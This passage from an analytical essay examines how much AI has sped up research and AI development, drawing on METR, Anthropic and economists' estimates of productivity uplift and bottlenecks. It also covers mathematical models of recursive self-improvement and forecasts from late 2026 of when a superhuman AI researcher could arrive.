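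The limit of nine depends on the values chosen for β, which were not measured in people or machines. If the person's β were 0.009, the limit would be 100. Success rates are easier to observe and set a similar limit. If 10% of drugs entering trials succeed now, choosing better drugs to test can produce at most ten times as many successes from the same number of trials.

Luuk also ran simulations in which some hypotheses become testable only after others succeed. When each test took 100 units of time, researchers with a β of 0.1 needed an average of 8,753 units to finish, those with a β of 0.9 needed 979, and perfect choosers needed 902. When each test took one unit, perfect choosers needed 9.4. A system with a large advantage over people can therefore still progress slowly if the tests are slow.

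Compulsory approvals reduced the advantage further, from 8.6 times to 2.8 in the version with fast tests. This follows from Amdahl's law, because a system that wastes little time on bad hypotheses spends a larger share of its time waiting for approval.

Luuk's formula assumes a fixed pool of hypotheses. In the simulations, each test removes a hypothesis, so the better chooser uses up the good ones early while the weaker chooser gradually removes the bad ones. The advantage was still below the limit when no improvements remained. It would have looked larger at an earlier milestone and would have disappeared if both had to test everything. However, the simulations have both choosing from the same hypotheses. If a better thinker succeeds with an idea that the person would never have had, the person never reaches that success and the ratio has no limit.

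The assumption that test time is fixed matters even more, and Luuk calls it the strongest assumption in the model. Suppose the researcher with a β of 0.9 first spends 200 units developing a method that makes every test ten times as fast. The work, including that development, then takes 298 units instead of 979, so the researcher finishes 29 times as fast as the person using the old method. Luuk points out that a new method needs testing too, but accepts that later tests could become much faster and that the simulations leave this out.

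### Ways around a bottleneck

Amodei expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but thinks intelligent systems will increasingly find ways around them. One way is to choose experiments that reveal more. A technician looking for one contaminated sample among 1,000 needs about 500 tests on average if each sample is tested separately. If the technician can mix samples and test half of the remaining ones together each time, ten tests are enough. Luuk argues that more informative tests would add little, because someone who always chose the best test would already need very few. But that person would still need one test for each success, while a single experiment that settled ten independent hypotheses would do the work of ten tests.

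Running tests in parallel also saves time, but it makes good choices less valuable. In Luuk's example with r at 5%, 14.5% of the person's choices pay off, compared with 90.5% of the machine's. If the outcomes are independent, the person needs 30 laboratories working in parallel for a 99% chance of at least one success, and the machine needs two. Both then finish in the time of a single test, so the machine needs fewer laboratories but finishes no sooner. Parallel testing can't shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the one before.

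Simulation can replace some experiments, but someone still has to check it against reality. Testing a prediction can take decades, as with the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. Redesigning the task can help more. Gustafson showed that parallel computers achieve greater speedups on larger problems, and osteoporosis trials might finish sooner if they measured bone density instead of waiting for fractures.

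Some delays that seem to come from slow experiments actually come from slow thinking. Amodei writes that biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that discoveries this important come about once a year and together drive more than half of all progress in biology. He also estimates that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as frequent, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

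Amodei is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, although both require at least a hundredfold speedup. The longer period leaves time for experiments that have to happen in sequence, while many other projects run alongside them. On this view, the possible speedup depends on the length of the period over which it is measured.

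### How fast organisations change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of that transformation. They cite people's resistance to self-driving cars, which the three researchers consider safer than human drivers. Similarly, a hospital with a better diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, reorganise its appointments and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and an even better system wouldn't necessarily make any of that faster.

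They associate Amodei's forecast, a little unfairly, with a view that often ignores such bottlenecks. His five factors include laws, habits and governments, and they disagree with him mainly about how quickly these constraints will ease. The economist Tyler Cowen takes a similar position in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). He agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress because he thinks institutions and laws will constrain it more.

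Kapoor and colleagues don't treat these constraints as permanent either. They want researchers to ask what prevents computer simulations from replacing some drug tests, and how regulators could work differently. New companies might also avoid part of the problem. A firm that starts with AI has no old routines to change, though it still faces the same regulators and customers.

Records of when projects start and finish each stage would be better evidence on this disagreement than the number of firms using AI, which can't settle it. Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* distinguishes how many firms adopt AI from how deeply it changes their work. If more intelligent systems can get around bottlenecks, the slow stages should get shorter as AI improves, even where the rules stay the same. If organisations set the pace, finished designs should pile up waiting for tests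 and approvals. The economist Lukas Althoff is building SciNet, a public database that could help. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Accelerating the Possible*, it divides sciences into research tasks to measure where AI speeds up discovery and where bottlenecks remain.

Comparing countries would help to distinguish delays caused by approval rules from those caused by biology. Developers in Australia and the United States can use much the same AI, so if it shortened early trials far more in Australia, the approval system would be the likely reason. Small gains in both countries would be harder to interpret, because the AI itself might not be good enough. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

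A more direct test is already under way at Formation Bio, a startup that uses AI to speed up the trials themselves (Perrigo, 2026, *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*). If its trials become several times shorter under the present rules, that would support Amodei's view. If AI saves time only on paperwork and finding patients until regulators change what they accept as proof, that would support Kapoor and colleagues.

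## How much AI has multiplied people's output so far

Most measurements of AI's effect on output come from AI research and from software teams, which finish work every day. Drug trials take years, so it will be some time before anyone knows how much AI has shortened them. The measured multipliers tend to be smaller when they cover more of the job. For example, Anthropic's engineers each produce about eight times as much code as they did before AI agents, while the company's models are improving perhaps twice as fast.

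### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each added eight times as much finished code per day to the company's shared codebase as they had in an earlier period. The article gives that period as 2021 to 2025, 2021 to 2024, and 2024 alone in different places. The last two give about the same baseline, because output per engineer was flat until 2025. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

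The eightfold figure is a line count, which measures quantity, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Coding is also only part of a researcher's job, so Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies for the whole job.

Kwa wanted to find *researcher uplift*, the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total useful output. An uplift of 3 means AI helps as much as making the researcher three times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. In the simplest model, where the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, the uplift is U = M^β. Here M is the factor by which code output grew, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

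Kwa is unsure about β. At 30% the uplift would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3. The elasticity matters much less:

| Elasticity | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code can't substitute for other work, researchers with fast agents soon have all the code they need and spend their time elsewhere, so eight times as much code implies a very large speedup per hour of coding. A smaller speedup explains the same output if code is a good substitute, because researchers then spend nearly all their time coding. The two effects almost cancel out, partly by luck, because the eightfold increase is close to the roughly 7.4-fold increase at which the estimate is least sensitive to the elasticity of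 substitution. Anthropic could narrow the range by recording how much time its researchers now spend coding.

### What the extra code is worth

The calculation treats a new line of code as equal to an old one, and Kwa gives three reasons to doubt that. One is that AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines to a task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than a factor of two, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 times the old level in early 2026 and later to 8 times.

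People also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a map of a project's tasks. AI may speed up such work more than 20-fold, but the resulting code might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. When Kwa separated low-stakes from high-stakes code and assumed that AI speeds up high-stakes work much less, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

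The model's third problem is its assumption that researchers divide their time in whatever way most helps the research. Some may write more code because they enjoy doing it with agents.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. In a comment that Kwa quotes, Nate Rush objects to drawing so much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI needs 1.5 times as many lines and roughly half of the code has very little value, the amount of real code has grown only about 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. The uplift could be higher if AI also helps with other work. A 1.3-fold speedup there would raise the simple estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

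Faster researchers still need chips for their experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling its rate of progress.

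### What workers report, and what trials measured

Researchers report larger gains when asked directly. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its model Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks whether Anthropic would be equally happy if its staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour, and calls an uplift that large very unlikely.

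Estimates of how much AI multiplies people's output depend on whether the question is about speed or value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would otherwise take 20. The researcher is 20 times as fast on that task, but if the chart is no more useful than an ordinary hour's work, AI has added no value. METR therefore asked 349 technical workers about both in a survey between February and April 2026. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR asked three questions about value, including how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need as a replacement, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of the value questions, respondents put the figure at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 a year later.

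Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how badly people had judged this before. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. One of the others seemed to have agents doing an impressive quantity of work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in volume than in value. In May, METR (2026) also criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report.

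The best evidence against trusting self-reports is a randomised trial from early 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in total, on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

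That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor, well before agents could work alone for hours. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Among developers who returned from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits the cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The two groups therefore worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast with AI.

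Even these figures are probably too low. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse. The researchers had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and they could not measure time reliably when someone ran several agents at once.

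Self-reports from 2026 could be as inflated as those from 2025. Developers in the first trial thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were actually 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Applying that factor to METR's survey would reduce the threefold gain in speed to a twofold one, and the doubling of value to a gain of about a third. This is only a rough guess, since people now have far more experience of working with AI. But the median of "2 times" depends heavily on how well people can estimate what they would have done in a month without AI.

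### The pace of progress at one company

A company can also look at how fast its models improve, which depends on everyone's work and on its chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, between August 12 and October 29, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

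The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give multipliers between 1.1 and 2.9. The 1.9 figure means that Anthropic made about two years of its earlier progress in one year, not that its models became twice as capable.

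When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR settled on about 2 overall, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 would mean that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to Kwa's 1.8, though the two estimates cover different months and could both be wrong. Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

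Other causes are harder to exclude. METR thinks factors besides AI probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently caused by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new type of model can therefore speed up progress even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

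Outsiders can't check METR's judgement about the cause. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR's staff also did not fully agree. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have sped up less.

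Anthropic's own statements have come close to METR's figure. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

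Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have multiplied researchers' labour by perhaps 10. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, labour must rise by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9. Cotra's estimate is higher because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about 12.

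An uplift of 10 would be far above Kwa's estimate for the spring, and better models can explain only some of the difference. Much of the difference comes from the assumed speedup in overall progress. If progress has sped up 1.4-fold instead of twofold, algorithms need to improve only about 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. Squaring that gives an uplift of 2.6 to 3.2, before allowing for harder ideas. METR's data are compatible with either speedup. The uplift at Anthropic could therefore be from about 2 to 10, though a figure near the lower end seems easier to reconcile with the amount of code and with METR's survey.

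### Discoveries outside the AI companies

A rise in useful output should eventually appear in the number of things people discover. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public records up to August 2026 and looked for changes in their slope. The clearest change was in security flaws in software:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
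|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times |

AI is confirmed to have found 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's show any sign of AI involvement. People don't always say when AI helped, so the true shares may be higher. Disclosures grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. The more serious categories generally grew less, and the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew less still, by 10%. Attackers sometimes take months to use a flaw, so the gap between 10% and 45% may narrow.

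Finding more flaws doesn't make software safer until someone acts on them. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first weeks of use on important systems, and that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

The number of new papers on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but paper counts are a poor measure of discoveries. In June, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers on the preprint server arXiv contained no more figures, tables or theorems than before. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because more authors shared each paper.

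Lists of famous problems are a better measure, though a sparse one. In 1998 the mathematician Stephen Smale listed 18 problems for the next century. By METR's count in August, mathematicians had resolved five of them, including one with AI, the Jacobian conjecture. Two of the problems that AI solved in the autumn, the Riemann hypothesis and the search for a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, are also on the list. Three were therefore resolved with AI in one year, about 20 times the earlier rate of four in roughly 27 years. This is the largest multiplier in any of the discovery data, but three events are too few to establish a rate, and these may have been the problems on the list best suited to AI.

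METR found no clear acceleration in a third area, the efficiency of software and algorithms. It examined seven long-running records, from data compression to the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013 and gained no faster in 2026. AI did set a record in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, cutting the time by 23%, but earlier human improvements had been as large.

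This is surprising, because efficiency is easy to measure and AI companies say their models are good at improving it. METR suggests that people may have spent much more on searching for security flaws, or that AI may be better suited to that work. It also suggests that companies may keep their efficiency gains secret, which would fit with the faster progress at Anthropic. If secrecy is the main reason, public records will understate AI's effect in the field where AI companies benefit most from it.

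Evidence on very small firms is weaker. Anthropic writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000, because each employee directs many agents, though this is more an expectation than a measurement. Respondents to METR's survey who worked at start-ups reported larger gains than others did, but these were again their own estimates. Revenue per employee would not be enough to measure the gain, since a one-person firm that buys in its design, accounting and customer service can look very productive without doing that work itself. A fair test would compare firms that sell the same product and count the labour behind everything they buy.

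### The distance to a hundredfold

None of the broad measures shows a gain close to a hundredfold. By Kwa's simple formula, a hundredfold researcher uplift from coding alone would require 10,000 times as much code of the old quality, because the other half of the job would stay as slow as before. By Greenblatt's formula, that uplift would make research only about 13 times as fast on the same chips, and a hundredfold speedup would require an uplift of more than 4,000. The formulas may not hold at these extremes. AI would probably be doing much of the thinking as well long before code output grew 10,000-fold.

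AI has multiplied a person's output a hundredfold, or nearly so, on a few narrow tasks. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors at Anthropic, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. If the work took the whole month, Claude was about 48 times as fast as a person. If the engineer spent less than two weeks supervising, each hour of supervision produced fixes that would have taken a person more than 100 hours. The search for new enzymes went at roughly 90 to 1,000 times a person's pace, judging by the tokens the agents used. Both jobs split easily into many separate pieces. Anthropic also says that nobody would have done the 800 fixes without AI, so four years of labour is a poor measure of their value.

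Some other large figures don't measure labour. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made the program run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. The figure of 52 measures how much faster the program runs, so it can't be used to work out how many people the model could replace. Anthropic did compare working times for an urgent fault that was crashing training jobs. Claude did in about two hours what would normally take two to three days, a gain of 8 to 12 times if a working day is eight hours.

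More open-ended research shows a smaller gain. Anthropic had agents work on how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and scored them by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. The agents' result was about four times as large, but they worked a combined 800 hours, compared with the roughly 80 hours two people work in a week, and used $18,000 of compute. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

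## Whether AI that improves AI could carry the growth further

Each improvement Anthropic's researchers make to their AI also gives them a better assistant for finding the next one. Their models have lately been improving about twice as fast as before. If this feedback loop is strong enough, the speedup could grow far beyond twofold even if the company bought no more chips and hired no more staff.

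In a 1965 passage that Ord quotes, the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that the machine could design a better one and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The usual name today is recursive self-improvement, although METR notes that some writers reserve the term for research without people or for faster-than-exponential growth.

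Good's argument shows that the process could repeat, but not that the gains would stay large. Suppose the first machine builds one that is 10% better, that machine builds one that is 5% better still, and the percentage gain keeps halving. Even if this continued forever, no machine would be as much as 22% better than the first.

### The growth equation

The simplest model of the loop is

dA/dt = kA^r

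A is some measure of AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, k sets the starting pace, and r is how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If r is below 1, ability keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is 1, the percentage growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises, and A reaches infinity on a finite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and it appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The model would stop matching reality before then, possibly after A had grown enormously.

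Jones's growth model gives a way to calculate r. In that model, dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers, δ is their productivity, λ is the parallel penalty, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let A be its computational efficiency, so that a fixed stock of chips C can run C · A workers. Replacing L with C · A gives

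dA/dt = δC^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

This is the simple equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β. In that case, the extra workers from each gain in efficiency more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find.

The time needed to multiply A by M is (M^(1−r) − 1)/((1 − r)k), or ln(M)/k if r is 1. The table uses a λ of 0.5 and an initial growth rate that would triple efficiency in a year, roughly the historical pace for algorithms. The growth is in the number of equally capable workers the same chips can run.

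| β | r | Time to a hundredfold | Time to a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 16 years | 1,800 years |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 8 years | 110 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.2 years | 12.6 years |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |

With β at 1, growth slows. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which adds only 41% to the research effort, but each further percentage gain then takes twice as much effort as it did before the doubling. By the time efficiency has risen a hundredfold, it is growing at a tenth of its original rate. With β at 0.25, a doubling raises the effort needed for each percentage gain by only 19%, so growth speeds up. The millionfold gain arrives a year after the hundredfold one, and about six weeks before the asymptote.

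A faster start would shorten all these times in proportion. If automated research began at ten times the historical pace, even the loop that fizzles would produce a hundredfold gain in 20 months, though a millionfold gain would still take 180 years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, to distinguish loops that fizzle from those that don't. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

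### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

Ord's main objection to models like this one is that, if A is efficiency, a millionfold increase in A means a million times as many workers who are no more intelligent than before. He calls this a labour explosion and says an important gap remains in modelling an actual intelligence explosion. He still treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

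He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching an asymptote. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their number because they learn a little from one another. Then dA/dt = kA log(A), and the number of digits in A grows exponentially, but A is still finite on every date.

In the equations so far, each improvement takes effect instantly. Real improvements come in steps, since a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time. He proves that an asymptote requires infinitely many loops in a finite period, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total time to stay finite. If a loop has any minimum duration, no asymptote is possible, however much each loop adds.

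An example that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how demanding this is. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, and the researchers would have about two minutes to complete the last one.

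Even without the asymptote, growth could still reach enormous multiples. If no doubling in this example could take less than a month, the hundredfold increase would still come after about four years and the millionfold after about five. If the minimum were six months, the two increases would take five and a half years and 12 years. Ord estimates that some loops take decades, such as replacing the machines that print chips. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and improving the software around a model can take seconds. The shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

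He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle at a fast but constant percentage rate, and finally level off. Measurements taken along the way could not show whether growth would level off, because that depends on how the loop behaves at levels of capability nobody has reached.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Researchers usually estimate r from the historical ratio λ/β, which is above 1 if efficiency has grown faster than research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. On that basis, the first systems that can fully automate AI development might produce much better ones within months, on the same chips. But the number of researchers is an incomplete measure of effort, because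 companies also bought far more computing power for experiments over the same years.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) calculate how much this matters in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If labour and compute are good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. With a share of 55%, r in the explosive example falls from 1.25 to 1.025, and the millionfold gain takes about 11 years instead of 3.5. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, as it did for the laboratory with too few experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then have caused one.

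To estimate the elasticity, they used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how much the companies' research compute per employee increased as wages rose relative to the price of computing. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. When they instead assumed that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

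The two results disagree because computing became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. As the price of each operation fell, companies used much more compute per employee, which looks like replacing people with chips. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which is what we would expect if researchers could not do without experiments.

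There are good reasons to distrust both estimates. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of the training runs should not have changed the first estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The second estimate assumes that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of experiments, so the estimate depends on how the number of employees changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

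A company could learn more from an experiment that gives some teams more researchers and others more chips, then compares their progress. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the loop directly. They ask whether progress is *self-sustaining*, meaning that it would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or training compute. In their model it is self-sustaining if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

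- **The return to research.** This is λ/β in Jones's model. They put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power have each roughly tripled every year.
- **The effect of better AI on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- **The effect of better algorithms on AI.** A 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index.

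The loop therefore sustains itself if each point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI did not clearly help engineers, and Anthropic's staff later reported being four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. Both the fourfold figure and its use here probably overstate the effect, since research also needs compute. If labour accounts for 55% of research effort, the gain falls to about 5% per point.

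However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase in the gain per point. If productivity went from twice to four times its old level over the last four points, each of those points raised it by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising.

The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how quickly algorithms become more efficient. The calculation assumes a threefold gain each year, but cited estimates run as high as tenfold. With a tenfold gain and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%. The estimate of 9% would then exceed it, meaning that the acceleration is already self-sustaining. With a gain of 2.5-fold, an estimate for the early stage of training, the threshold rises to 18%. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers AI companies should publish, such as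 how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows and how they divide their research budgets.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe several ways an acceleration could stall. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step a million times as efficient would make the whole only twice as efficient. Progress would be fast at first, then stall until AI could help with the other step. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in larger training runs, so they would add little if compute stopped growing. But they don't consider the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and METR's summary of the paper concludes that an extended and rapid acceleration is possible.

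### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled persuaded several forecasters that the feedback loop of AI improving AI was already strengthening. Cotra writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Researchers working ten times faster with AI would build models that speed them up further. But as the easy ideas run out, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old pace.

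The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts a few days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

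They used several methods, which gave these dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup from AI | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
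| Extending Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that researchers report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on data from one company and share some inputs. If Anthropic's overall speedup were only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, the 80% of the gain attributed to AI would be a speedup of about 1.24-fold, not the 1.7-fold that Lifland and colleagues used.

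Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. A surprise like this is a reason to revise the model, but also to suspect the measurement. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts were only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. A single report then changed the forecasts substantially, and another could change them again.

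The measured acceleration also isn't enough to determine r. The pace of progress might have doubled because each improvement now leads to larger ones, or because coding agents gave it a one-time boost. If the first explanation is right, further doublings should follow. If the second is right, the feedback loop could still die out. Results from several more generations of models would help show which is right, but by then a strong loop could already have advanced AI considerably.

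METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It also found no strong diminishing returns, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic removed the analysis behind these findings, along with other material.

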